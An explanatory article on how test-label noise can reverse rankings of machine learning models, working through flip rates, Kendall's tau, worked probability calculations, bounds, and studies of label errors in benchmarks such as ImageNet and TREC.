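# Can a ranking of models flip when the test labels are measured again? Estimating the probability of ranking error under label noise

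## What does it mean for a ranking of models to be wrong?

Machine learning researchers compare models by running them on a test set, a collection of items such as questions, photographs, or search queries paired with documents. Each item has a label, which is the answer somebody recorded for it. A model's score summarises how well its outputs match the labels. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items on which output and label agree. Sorting the models by score gives a ranking.

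The labels come from annotators, who may be crowdworkers, experts or other models, and annotators make mistakes and disagree. If somebody collected the labels again, some would differ, the scores would change, and two models with similar scores might swap ranks.

Suppose the test set holds 100 online comments, each labeled "offensive" or "not offensive". Model A matches the label on 80 comments and model B on 78. Both models are right on 74 comments and both are wrong on 16. On the other 10, called discordant items, exactly one model is right, A on six and B on four. Because there are only two possible labels, the models gave the same answer on the 90 comments that aren't discordant, so changing a label there moves both scores together. Changing the label on a discordant item moves a point from one model to the other. If new labels differed only on two of the six discordant items that A got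 right, B would lead by 80 to 78.

Whether the second set of labels corrected the ranking or made it wrong depends on why the labels changed and what the test was supposed to measure.

### Where label noise comes from

Label noise is the difference between the recorded labels and the labels the test is meant to use. Some of it comes from slips, where an annotator knows the answer but misreads the comment or clicks the wrong button. Slips are roughly random, and a second attempt would usually correct them.

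Labels can also differ because careful people disagree, for example about whether a joke is offensive. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, traces such differences to ambiguous items, uncertain annotators, genuine differences of view, and questions with more than one correct answer. Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be right.

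Systematic error shifts labels the same way every time. If the instructions don't mention sarcasm, most annotators may label sarcastic insults as harmless, and hiring more annotators under the same instructions will reproduce the mistake.

These sources are easier to define than to tell apart in real data. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tries to separate them for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Several annotators explained each label they gave, and the explanations were then judged for validity. An unusual label can then count as variation if its explanation is valid and as an error if it is not. The paper was motivated by the view that researchers still know little about how to distinguish variation from error.

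### Measuring again

A re-measurement scores the same models again with fresh labels. These can be collected from the same annotator on the same items, from other annotators on the same items, or on new items. Each choice shows a different part of the noise.

Having the same annotator relabel items isolates the inconsistency within one person. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a close parallel in the *repeatability condition of measurement*. As defined in the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), it requires the same procedure, the same operators, and the same or similar objects, measured a short time apart. The usual method in annotation is to show people some of their old items again after a delay. This takes time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites a warning from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff that repeating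 the task can itself make annotators careless.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) tested whether people repeat their own labels on four language tasks, including spotting offensive comments. For each task, they chose 50 items on which the original annotators had disagreed strongly, and had 16 crowdworkers label them twice, two weeks apart. Workers repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time, and the most consistent worker did so 81.5% of the time. Two different workers agreed 66.7% of the time. Because the items were chosen for disagreement, the 26% inconsistency is not an estimate of the noise rate in an ordinary test set. The result does suggest that much of the apparent disagreement between people also occurs within one person.

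Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to use the two agreement figures to diagnose each item, but this failed. They reasoned that people who are consistent with themselves but differ from one another probably hold different opinions, while people who are also inconsistent with themselves probably face an ambiguous item. When two researchers sorted items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their categories did not match the agreement figures, and the two researchers agreed poorly with each other.

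The larger body of evidence on repeat judgments comes from duplicate documents in TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a long-running evaluation of search systems. Paid assessors judge whether documents are relevant to a topic, meaning a search request, and one assessor normally handles all the documents for a topic. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, found that TREC's files contained many near-identical documents, such as mirrored web pages and reissued news stories, so assessors had unknowingly judged the same text twice. They identified the pairs with a text-similarity score and checked samples by hand; about 3% turned out not to be duplicates.

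With relevance as a yes-or-no label, the assessors contradicted themselves on 15% to 19% of the pairs, depending on the collection. With three levels of relevance, the rate reached 24% in gov2, the largest collection, a crawl of US government web pages. Scholer and colleagues counted only pairs in which the assessor had found at least one document relevant, which raises the percentage because it leaves out every pair the assessor consistently rejected. They regard their count of errors as a lower bound, however, since assessors must also judge some documents without a duplicate inconsistently.

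Part of the inconsistency is drift, which is closer to systematic error than to a slip. If assessors only made slips, the time between two judgments should not affect whether they agree. *Relatively Relevant* (Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, 2010), a preliminary study, made this argument and found that time did matter. In the 2011 figures for gov2, contradictory pairs were on average 213 documents apart in the judging order, and consistent pairs 131. The difference went the same way in all five groups of collections, but it was statistically significant in only three. Assessors seem to have forgotten their criteria or changed them as they worked. They were also more likely to call a document relevant if they had just called the previous one relevant.

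Having other annotators label the same items also introduces differences between people. In JCGM's vocabulary, a reproducibility condition allows the operators to change. Search researchers have long re-measured labels this way. Voorhees (2000) found in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* that system rankings stayed highly correlated when the assessors changed.

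When the repeat uses new items as well as new labels, the ranking can also change because of which items were chosen. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet, a well-known image classification benchmark, by rebuilding its test set with the original procedure. As Dorner and Hardt (2024) recount in *Don't Label Twice*, models scored lower on the new set but kept nearly the same order. Such a repeat would not reveal a fault in the labelling procedure, because the new labels would have the same fault.

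### Which order is the true one?

A ranking error occurs when a measurement puts two models in the opposite of their true order. To use this definition, we must first define the true order, and there are at least three reasonable ways to do so.

Some tasks have a correct answer regardless of what annotators think. A biopsy, for example, can show whether the shadow on a scan was a tumour. Dorner and Hardt define the better model for such tasks in general terms. Each item x comes from a distribution and has a correct label y(x). The risk of a model c is the probability that c(x) differs from y(x), and the better of two models is the one with the lower risk. Because this probability covers all the items the test could have drawn, 100 perfectly labelled comments can still give the wrong order by chance. If we cared only about those 100 comments, we would define the true order on them alone, and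 perfect labels would always give the right order.

Offensiveness has no objective test comparable to a biopsy, so Dorner and Hardt define the correct label y(x) as the majority vote of the whole population of crowdworkers. The vote is hypothetical, but it gives y(x) a definite meaning and leaves the mathematics unchanged. If there are two possible labels and no tie, an annotator drawn at random from that population is more likely than not to be right on any given item, because the correct label is the one most of the population would choose. Labels can then be wrong more often than right only if the annotators come from a different population or work under different instructions from the voters.

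Other researchers think the vote discards too much. Dorner and Hardt cite Aroyo and Welty, who argued in 2013 that many tasks lack an objective ground truth and that labels should record annotators' disagreement. On this view, the target for each item is a distribution of opinions, say 55% "offensive" and 45% "not offensive". A model's score might then be how often it would agree with a randomly chosen annotator.

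The choice of standard can reverse the order of two models. Take the 10 discordant comments again, and suppose that the population's majority sides with A on six and with B on four, as the recorded labels did. Suppose also that opinion is split 55 to 45 on A's six comments and 95 to 5 on B's four. By majority vote, A wins six to four. By expected agreement with a random annotator, A scores 6 × 0.55 + 4 × 0.05 = 3.5 and B scores 6 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.95 = 6.5, so B wins. A test that ranks B first is therefore wrong if the standard is the majority vote but right if it is expected agreement.

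In metrology, JCGM defines a true quantity value as one consistent with the definition of the quantity, and notes that an incomplete definition leaves a set of true values. It calls the uncertainty this causes "definitional uncertainty", which is the smallest uncertainty any measurement can achieve in practice. If a task is loosely worded, both orderings of two close models may be consistent with it, and then no number of extra labels can decide between them.

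Interpretive tasks may always be in that position. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the causal function of each, then do it again months later. In every myth, the expert divided the text in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. Shvets holds that such annotation has no ground truth that could settle which reading was accurate.

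### Flips and ranking errors

A flip occurs when two measurements put a pair of models in opposite orders, so a second set of labels can reveal one. A ranking error occurs when the measured order differs from the true order, and it usually can't be observed because the true order is unknown. The term "error rate" can be misleading in the literature. *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error* (Voorhees and Buckley, 2002) uses it for a flip rate, the chance that repeating the comparison on the same number of new topics would change the conclusion.

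Under favourable conditions one rate can be calculated from the other. Suppose two independent measurements each get a pair of models in the right order with probability p. They disagree when one is right and the other wrong. The probability that only the first is right is p(1 − p), and the probability that only the second is right is the same, so

P(flip) = 2p(1 − p).

If the flip rate is 10%, solving 2p(1 − p) = 0.10 gives p ≈ 0.947, an error rate of about 5.3%. The error rate is roughly half the flip rate because exactly one of the two measurements is wrong in every flip. The remaining 0.28 percentage points come from cases in which both measurements are wrong and therefore agree.

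In practice the 10% is often an average over many pairs of models, some far apart and some nearly tied, and then 5.3% is only a minimum. Suppose 80% of the pairs never flip and each measurement ranks the other 20% at random. Those 20% flip half the time and are wrong half the time, so the average flip rate and the average error rate are both 10%. As long as each measurement is right at least half the time on every pair, the average error rate is between 5.3% and 10%.

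Shared bias can break that proviso. The equation 2p(1 − p) = 0.10 has a second solution, p ≈ 0.053, in which each measurement is wrong about 95% of the time. In the earlier example, where the instructions don't mention sarcasm, suppose B is really the better model because it recognises sarcastic insults and A does not. Annotators who label those insults harmless will count B's correct answers as errors, and so will new annotators given the same instructions. The two measurements will nearly always agree, and nearly always put the wrong model first. With a strong enough bias, the flip rate falls to zero while the error rate rises to 100%.

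The flip rate can also understate the error rate, though less severely, when the labels are unbiased. If the true order is the order over all comments and two teams label the same 100, an unrepresentative sample can push both measurements toward the same wrong order. Random label noise also shrinks the measured gap between two models, so chance in the sampling or the labeling is more likely to reverse a close pair.

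### Counting swapped pairs

For more than two models, researchers need a measure of how far apart two rankings are. The usual choice is Kendall's tau (τ). Take every possible pair of models, and count the pairs that the two rankings place in opposite orders. Without ties,

τ = 1 − 2 × (swapped pairs ÷ all pairs).

Identical rankings have τ = 1, and a ranking and its exact reverse have τ = −1. Five models make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours lowers τ from 1 to 0.8. The share of swapped pairs is (1 − τ)/2, so a τ of 0.9 means that 5% of pairs have changed order. Urbano and Marrero (2016), in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results*, point out that this share is also the probability that the two rankings put a randomly chosen pair of models in opposite orders.

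Tau can compare two measurements, in which case the swapped pairs are flips, or a measurement with the true ranking, in which case they are ranking errors. If errors are independent and have the same probability p for every pair, two measurements disagree on a pair with probability 2p(1 − p), and the τ between them is the square of the τ between either one and the true ranking. Each noisy ranking should therefore be closer to the true ranking than to another noisy ranking.

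TREC's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports a mean τ of 0.9632 among rankings that each use one judge's labels, and a mean τ of 0.9563 between those rankings and the one from adjudicated labels, in which the judges' differences have been settled. If the adjudicated labels are the standard and the judges' errors were independent, the second figure should be roughly 0.98. The single-judge rankings are slightly closer to each other than to the standard, probably because the judges' labels overlap or the judges share a bias. The effect is small, with about 2.2% of pairs ordered differently from the standard.

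Drift in one assessor's judgments can change a ranking more. Scholer and colleagues split the relevant documents for each topic into those judged early and those judged late, and ranked the same search systems by each half. Over eight years of TREC, the τ between the two rankings ranged from 0.396 to 0.702. On gov2 it was 0.609, so about a fifth of all pairs of systems flipped. In comparison, 1,000 random splits of the same judgments gave values between 0.764 and 0.946. Shifting criteria may not be the only cause, because in the older collections the judging order also followed the news source.

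Tau weights a swap at the bottom of the table the same as one at the top, where most readers look. So Scholer and colleagues also compared the ten best systems under the early judgments with the ten best under the late ones. The two lists shared between three and eight systems, depending on the year.

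## How does random label noise change a comparison of two models?

A ranking changes when at least one pair of models swaps order, so we can start with a single pair. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and two possible labels. On the true labels, model A alone is right on 60 items and model B alone is right on 40. The models give the same answer on the other 900, so A leads by 20 items, or two percentage points of accuracy.

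Suppose annotators now supply the labels, and each label is wrong with probability η = 10%, regardless of the item or the models' answers, so label accuracy is q = 0.9. About 100 of the 1,000 labels will be wrong, but only the ten or so on the 100 discordant items affect A's lead, and each of those changes it by two.

### Relabelling the same items

Each discordant item counts as +1 if A gets the point and −1 if B does. A's lead is the sum of these 100 numbers.

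On true labels, A's 60 items are all +1. With noisy labels each is +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, so its average contribution is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In general the average is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is the same as 1 − 2η. B's 40 items contribute −0.8 each on average. The expected lead is therefore

60 × 0.8 − 40 × 0.8 = 16.

The noise shrinks the expected lead from 20 to 16, and it would shrink any other lead by the same factor of 0.8. On average, A loses six points to B and gains four from B. It loses more than it gains only because it started with more points than B.

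The actual lead will vary around 16. A quantity that is +1 or −1 with mean 0.8 has variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the sum of 100 independent ones has variance 36 and a standard deviation of 6. For B to catch up, the lead has to fall 16 below its expected value, which is 2.67 standard deviations. Under a normal approximation, the probability of this is about 0.4%.

Summing the binomial probabilities exactly gives a slightly higher probability of error than the normal approximation, which is least accurate in the far tail, where this event lies. B comes out ahead in 0.29% of relabellings and the two models tie in 0.42%, so the probability of the wrong order is 0.50% if a coin toss breaks ties. All the exact figures below also count a tie as half an error. By the formula 2p(1 − p), two independent relabellings of these items would put A and B in opposite orders about 1% of the time.

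So a 10% noise rate alone rarely reverses a 60-to-40 result on a fixed set of items. But most benchmark users want to know which model is better on all items of this kind, not just on these 1,000.

### The gap indicator

Dorner and Hardt describe the wider problem using the gap indicator, G. For a randomly drawn item and a label collected for it, G is +1 if only the better model matches the label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if the models give the same answer. The average of G over the test items is the better model's measured accuracy minus the worse model's, so the test picks the better model exactly when this average is positive.

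Their Proposition 1 gives the distribution of G when the errors of the two models and of the annotator are all independent. Let the worse model have accuracy p and the better one p + ε. The better model can win an item in two ways. Either it and the label are right while the worse model is wrong, with probability (p + ε)(1 − p)q, or it and the label are both wrong while the worse model is right, with probability p(1 − p − ε)(1 − q). Adding the two and simplifying gives

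P(G = +1) = qε + p(1 − p − ε)

P(G = −1) = (1 − q)ε + p(1 − p − ε)

and G is 0 the rest of the time. The second term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the expected value of G is (2q − 1)ε. This is the shrinkage from the worked example in general form: the true gap ε, multiplied by 2q − 1.

Label noise hardly changes the spread of G. The probability that G is not zero is the sum of the two lines, ε + 2p(1 − p − ε), which does not depend on q. A wrong label reverses the sign of G on a discordant item but does not change which items are discordant. The variance of G is this probability minus the square of G's expected value, and that square is tiny for two close models.

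The assumption that the models err independently is unrealistic, because models tend to fail on the same hard items. Dorner and Hardt drop it in their Proposition 2. What matters then is the share of items on which only the better model is right, call it b, and the share on which only the worse model is right, call it w. If labels are equally accurate on both groups, then

P(G = +1) = qb + (1 − q)w

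P(G = −1) = (1 − q)b + qw

and the expected value is (2q − 1)(b − w), which is again (2q − 1)ε. The proposition also allows labels to be less accurate on one group than on the other, and in that case noise can favour the worse model.

Shared mistakes make two models easier to compare. In the example, b is 6% and w is 4%, so 100 items in 1,000 are discordant. Two models with 80% and 78% accuracy and independent errors would have the same two-point gap but about 332 discordant items, so their measured gap would vary more from sample to sample. With clean labels and a fresh sample of 1,000 items, the independent pair would be ranked in the wrong order about 14% of the time, against about 2% for the pair in the example.

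### Drawing new items as well

Suppose, then, that A alone is right on 6% of all the items the test could have drawn, and B alone on 4%. Each measurement draws 1,000 new items and labels each of them once with 10% noise. The probabilities for one item are

P(G = +1) = 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.058

P(G = −1) = 0.1 × 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.042.

The expected lead over 1,000 items is 16, as before. The variance of one G is 0.1 − 0.016² = 0.0997, so the lead has a variance of 99.7 and a standard deviation of almost exactly 10. For B to come out ahead, the lead now has to fall only 1.6 standard deviations below its expected value. The normal approximation gives a 5.5% probability of a wrong order, and the exact figure is 5.4%.

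With clean labels, the expected lead would be 20 and the standard deviation would still be almost exactly 10. The chance of ranking B first would then be 2.3% by the normal approximation and 2.2% by exact calculation. Noise more than doubles that chance by moving the expected lead closer to zero.

Labelling accounts for 36 (the figure from the fixed set of items) of the total variance of 99.7, and the choice of items accounts for the other 64. Anyone who relabels the same test set to see how stable a ranking is will observe only the labelling part. In this example they would see flips about 1% of the time, while two complete repeats with new items and new labels would disagree about 10% of the time.

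The probability of a reversal also depends on how the noise is distributed across items when the same items are relabelled, but not when new items are drawn. Suppose that the 10% noise on discordant items came entirely from 20 ambiguous items on which annotators split evenly, 12 of them among A's 60 and eight among B's 40, and that the other 80 always received the right label. The average noise rate and the expected lead would not change, but relabelling the same items would reverse the order only about 0.01% of the time, because the labels of 80 of the 100 items would never change. The error probability with new items would remain 5.4%, since the distribution of G for a randomly drawn item is the same.

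### How many more items noise costs

The chance of a wrong order depends on the number of standard deviations between the expected lead and zero. For n new items this is roughly

√n × (1 − 2η) × ε ÷ √d,

where d is the share of discordant items. Noise multiplies the expression by 1 − 2η, and extra items can make up for it only through the square root. To keep the same error probability, a noisy test therefore needs about

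1/(1 − 2η)²

times as many items as a clean one. At η = 10% that is 1/0.64, or 1.56, so about 1,560 noisy items do the work of 1,000 clean ones.

The cost rises slowly at first and then very fast. The table keeps the 60-to-40 example and changes only the noise rate.

| Noise rate η | Expected lead of A | Items needed to match a clean test | Wrong order, same items relabelled | Wrong order, new items |
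|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 1× | 0% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 18 | 1.23× | 0.01% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 16 | 1.56× | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 12 | 2.8× | 6.8% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 8 | 6.25× | 19% | 21% |
| 40% | 4 | 25× | 34% | 34% |

At a 50% noise rate the labels are random, so the expected lead is zero and adding items does not help. The last two columns converge because at high noise rates nearly all the variance comes from the labels, so it matters little whether the items are new.

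*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimated that label errors average at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, and make up at least 6% of ImageNet's validation set. If errors at the 3.3% rate were random and each item had two possible labels, A's expected lead would be 18.7, and the chance of a wrong order with new items would rise from 2.2% to 3.0%. On that evidence, random noise is a modest problem in such benchmarks and the limited number of items is a larger one, though both estimated error rates are lower bounds.

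The average noise rate over the whole test set can also mislead, because the η in these formulas is the rate on the discordant items. Annotators probably make more mistakes on hard items, and hard items are where models differ. Suppose 50 of a test's 1,000 labels are wrong, a noise rate of 5%. If the errors were spread evenly, five would fall on the 100 discordant items. If 20 fell there, the relevant noise rate would be 20%, and the chance of a wrong order with new items would be 11.5% instead of 3.5%. Checking a random sample of labels would only estimate the overall 5%. Checking the labels of the items on which the two models disagree is enough to judge how safe a particular comparison is.

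If the noise rate η is known, dividing the measured lead by 1 − 2η corrects for the shrinkage. At η = 0.1, a measured lead of 16 becomes an estimated true lead of 20. This gives a better estimate of how far apart the models are, but no more evidence about which is ahead, because the division increases the standard deviation by the same factor.

### Exact probabilities and guaranteed bounds

Dorner and Hardt use repeated convolution to compute the exact probability of ranking two models in the wrong order. They start with the distribution of G for one item and use it to compute the distribution of the lead over two items, then four, and so on. For 1,000 items, nine doublings and five further combinations are enough.

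Theorists often work with upper bounds instead. A bound is a formula that the true error probability can never exceed. The usual one comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and in Dorner and Hardt's version it covers the chance that the better model fails to win outright, so that a tie counts as a full error:

P(B ties or wins) ≤ exp(−n × E[G]² ÷ 2).

In the example, E[G] is 0.016 and n is 1,000, so the bound is exp(−0.128), or about 88%. The exact probability of a tie or a win for B is about 6.0%, so the bound is correct but too loose to be of much use to a test designer.

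The bound is so loose because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the mean of G and its range, −1 to 1. The bound must therefore hold even if G is +1 or −1 on every item, but here G is 0 on nine items in ten. Applying the inequality to only the 100 discordant items, where the mean of G is 0.16, gives exp(−1.28), or about 0.28.

Cramér's theorem uses the whole distribution of G and arrives at nearly the same number without that manoeuvre. Write x, y and z for the probabilities that G is +1, −1 and 0, and S for the sum of G over n items. For any t ≥ 0, the quantity exp(−tS) is at least 1 whenever S ≤ 0, so its average is at least the probability that S ≤ 0. Because the items are independent, that average is

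(x × exp(−t) + y × exp(t) + z)ⁿ.

The bound holds for every t, so the best choice is the t that makes the expression smallest. This happens when exp(t) = √(x/y), and the result is

P(B ties or wins) ≤ (2√(xy) + z)ⁿ.

With x = 0.058, y = 0.042 and z = 0.9, the bracket is 0.99871, and its 1,000th power is about 0.28.

That is still more than four times the exact figure, so neither bound is an estimate of how likely a ranking is to be wrong. Reading "at most 28%" as "about 28%" would greatly overstate the chance of error. The bounds also overstate how many items a test needs. Keeping the probability of a tie or a win for B under 5% in the example takes about 1,100 items by the exact calculation, about 2,300 by Cramér's bound, and about 23,400 by Hoeffding's.

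Bounds are useful when an exact calculation is awkward or a proof has to cover every case. Cramér's theorem also shows that its bound has the correct rate, meaning that as n grows, the logarithm of the true error probability, divided by n, approaches log(2√(xy) + z). Dorner and Hardt needed this property to compare ways of spending a labelling budget, because loose upper bounds on the error probabilities of two designs cannot show which design is better.

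Bounds on the probability of a ranking error can also be added across many comparisons. Dorner and Hardt give an example with a 10-point margin between the best model and its rivals, model and label accuracies of about 75%, and 1,500 items with one label each. Adding Cramér bounds guarantees that the best of more than 17 models will come first with at least 95% probability, while Hoeffding's bound cannot guarantee this for even two models.

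### More than two possible labels

Dorner and Hardt's results are for binary labels. With more classes, a wrong label can take a point from one model without giving one to the other. If the true label of a photograph is "wolf", A answers "wolf", B answers "dog" and the annotator writes "fox", both models are marked wrong. The difference between their scores changes by one point, instead of two as in the binary case.

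Suppose that there are c classes and that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the c − 1 others. On an item that A alone gets right, the label is correct with probability 1 − η and matches B's wrong answer with probability η/(c − 1). A's expected contribution is therefore

1 − η − η/(c − 1) = 1 − cη/(c − 1).

The same factor appears in a formula that Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, derived for a related problem, which is to decide when to stop training a model if the only labels available for checking its progress are noisy. Write R for a model's error rate on clean labels. Its expected error rate on noisy labels is

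R × (1 − cη/(c − 1)) + η.

The final η term is the same for every model, so it cancels in a comparison and only the factor remains. The factor is 1 − 2η when c = 2. With 10% noise, it is 0.89 for ten classes and approaches 0.9 as the number of classes grows.

Toner and Storkey tested the formula on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after changing 36% of the labels at random. They measured a neural network's clean and noisy accuracy after each pass through the training data, and the points lay almost exactly on the predicted line. At that noise rate the factor is 0.6, so a model that is 95% accurate on the clean labels should score 61% on the noisy ones, while a model that guesses at random should score 10% on both. Models with different clean accuracies keep their order as their scores move toward chance.

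The factor is easier to interpret if we describe the noise by the share of labels replaced at random. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) defines uniform noise as a process that discards each label with probability r and draws a replacement at random from all c classes. On average, one replacement in c is correct, so the noise rate is η = r(c − 1)/c. Substituting this into the factor gives 1 − r. A randomly drawn label favours neither model on average, so the expected gap shrinks by exactly the fraction of labels replaced. In the two-way example, replacing 20% of the labels with coin tosses makes 10% of the labels wrong and shrinks the lead by 20%. It helps to check which quantity a paper reports, because with two classes r = 20% and η = 10% describe the same noise.

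With more than two classes, the models can also give different wrong answers to the same item, and a wrong label can then match one of them by luck. These items favour neither model on average and only add scatter. Suppose the worked example has ten classes instead of two, and the models give different wrong answers on another 50 items. The expected lead is then 17.8, and the chance of a wrong order with new items is about 3%, compared with 5.4% for two classes. Matching a clean test takes about 1.2 times as many items instead of 1.56.

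Annotators rarely err uniformly. Like models, they confuse wolves with dogs far more often than with teapots. If a wrong label usually matches the answer of the model that is wrong, the factor for a ten-class test falls from 0.89 toward the two-class value of 0.8. It cannot fall below 0.8 as long as the noise rate on the discordant items is 10% whichever model is right. The two-class formula is therefore a reasonable worst case for random noise in a test with many classes.

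These results depend on scoring the models by accuracy. Uniform noise preserves the order because exactly one of the c possible labels counts any given answer as right, so random labels give no answer an advantage. Scores that reward confidence lack this property. Log loss, for example, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the recorded label, averaged over items, so lower is better. Suppose that on every item of a two-way test A assigns 99% to the true label and B assigns 90%. On clean labels A ranks first, with a loss of 0.01 against 0.11. If 10% of the labels are wrong, A's greater confidence gives it a much larger loss on each of them, and the expected losses become 0.47 for A and 0.33 for B. B now ranks first, and adding more items with the same noise makes that result more certain.

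## When does label noise favour the wrong model?

Random noise shrinks the better model's expected lead but cannot reverse it, so a larger test makes the correct ranking more likely. This can fail when the labels are less accurate on the items that only the better model gets right. The better model then loses more points than the worse one, and if the difference is large enough, the worse model has the higher expected score. In that case, a larger test makes the wrong ranking more likely.

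### The flip condition

Keep the two-way labels, and let b and c be the shares of items that only the better and only the worse model gets right (b and w in the last section). The labels are correct with probability q_b on the first group and q_w on the second. Each group's contribution shrinks by its own factor, so the expected gap is

(2q_b − 1)b − (2q_w − 1)c.

This is the general form of Dorner and Hardt's Proposition 2. As long as q_w is above one half, the gap turns negative when

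(2q_b − 1) ÷ (2q_w − 1) < c ÷ b.

In the running example, b is 6% and c is 4%. Suppose the labels are 95% accurate on the items that only the worse model gets right. The worse model then keeps 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points. The better model keeps 6(2q_b − 1) points, so the order reverses if the labels are less than 80% accurate on the items that only the better model gets right.

At 75% accuracy, the expected gap is 0.5 × 6 − 0.9 × 4 = −0.6 points. By the normal approximation, the worse model ranks first in about 73% of tests with 1,000 new items and about 97% of tests with 10,000. If the same number of wrong labels were spread evenly across the two groups, the ranking would be right about 91% of the time with 1,000 items and almost always with 10,000.

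Very few wrong labels can make a test favour the wrong model. In the example, the labels are wrong on 15 of the 60 items that only the better model gets right and on two of the other 40. If the remaining 900 labels were correct, 98.3% of the test's labels would be correct, and it would still favour the wrong model. If every wrong label falls on an item that only the better model gets right, each one moves the gap by two items, so wrong labels on half a percent of items are enough to cancel a lead of one percentage point. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a field where this could happen. The leading systems for picking the meaning a word has in a sentence are within a point of one another, and a few percent of the reference labels are wrong.

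Dorner and Hardt rule out the reversal by assuming that q_b is at least as high as q_w. They have good reason to expect this. If, for example, the better model fails only on the hardest 10% of items and the worse model guesses, then every item that only the worse model gets right is among the hardest. Annotators also make mistakes on those items, so the noise mostly lowers the worse model's score. Dorner and Hardt's counterexample is a worse model that was trained on part of the test set. It has learned the recorded labels, including the wrong ones, so it scores points where the better model gives the true answer and the label is wrong.

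A model can learn the same mistakes without seeing the test set, if the people who labelled its training data made them too.

### Hard items

How label noise on hard items affects a comparison of models depends on how annotators label those items. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) assumes that annotators always agree on easy items and toss a coin on hard ones. Test builders often keep only the items on which annotators agreed, but this leaves some hard items in the test because two coin tosses agree half the time. If two annotators agree on 900 items out of 1,000 and disagree on 100, there are probably about 100 more hard items among the 900, and with 95% confidence at most 125.

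Suppose two models do equally well on the easy items and match the coin-toss labels on the 125 hard items only by luck. The difference between their scores then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about eight items. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman used Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, to conclude that chance could explain a difference of up to 35 items, or 3.9% of the test. The normal approximation, which they recommend when there are many hard items, gives a less cautious figure of about 16.

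This noise is still random, so its effect shrinks as the test grows. Real annotators' errors may be less neutral than coin flips. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman argue that hard items probably cluster, because certain combinations of features make an item hard, and that a classifier can learn how people respond to those combinations. They cite Reidsma and op den Akker, whose classifier, trained on one annotator's labels, agreed much better with that annotator's test labels than with another annotator's. They also cite Reidsma and Carletta's finding that an annotator who overuses one category can inflate a classifier's measured accuracy, because the classifier overuses the same category and so matches the annotator's mistakes. If only one of two models has learned such a habit, its score is inflated relative to the other's.

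They advise testing only on items where the annotators agree and reporting an estimate of the remaining noise. This removes much of the random guessing but not any bias that all the annotators share.

### Label errors in ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for shared mistakes in well-known benchmarks in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). Checking every label in the ten test sets by hand would have been too expensive, so they first used confident learning to find labels that might be wrong. A model predicted the label of each test item without having trained on that item. The researchers estimated how many labels were wrong from the mismatches between the predictions and the recorded labels. They then flagged that many items, starting with those where the model most preferred another label to the recorded one.

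Five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a random sample. They could choose the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither, and the researchers counted the label as wrong if fewer than three chose the recorded one. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. ImageNet had 2,916 wrong labels, a rate of about 6%.

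Those rates leave out errors the model did not flag. When experts reviewed a random sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which suggests a total rate near 20%. In more than half of those cases, the experts thought both the recorded label and the alternative were right, which suggests that a large part of the 20% comes from photographs that show two things.

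Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it greatly changed their ranking on the 1,428 images for which most of the workers had agreed on a new label. On these images, NASNet-large, a big network, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first.

To see when this would matter for a whole test, the researchers raised the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet from 2.9% by randomly removing correctly labelled ones. At 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 in accuracy on the corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, VGG-11 overtook the larger VGG-19 after a rise of about five points. The original labels still tended to favour the larger networks, so anyone relying on them would have chosen the wrong model. However, reaching 9% on ImageNet meant removing about 70% of the correctly labelled images, so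 the experiment suggests a risk for datasets with more label errors but does not show that the published ImageNet ranking was wrong.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce systematic label errors more faithfully. If annotators often label one kind of animal as another, a network with enough capacity can learn the error as a pattern, while a small network learns only the broad distinction. They also suggest that designers tuned newer, larger networks over the years to score well on the original test labels. They present both explanations as hypotheses, and allow that large networks might instead be more sensitive to a shift between training labels and corrected test labels.

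Their choice of images may also have exaggerated the contrast. They used a ResNet-50 to flag suspect ImageNet labels, and the 1,428 images are those where workers confirmed the label it preferred. Networks that behave like it therefore have a handicap on the original labels and an advantage on the corrected ones, where ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

Label errors can also work against strong models. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied image benchmarks whose builders had selected pictures that earlier models got wrong, which also picks up mislabelled ones. When the researchers accepted additional correct answers, the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of that model's original errors were on images for which none of the accepted answers had been correct. The ranking changed less than the scores. On the ImageNet half of the benchmark, with strict scoring, the top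 ten models moved by at most two places.

### Language models as graders

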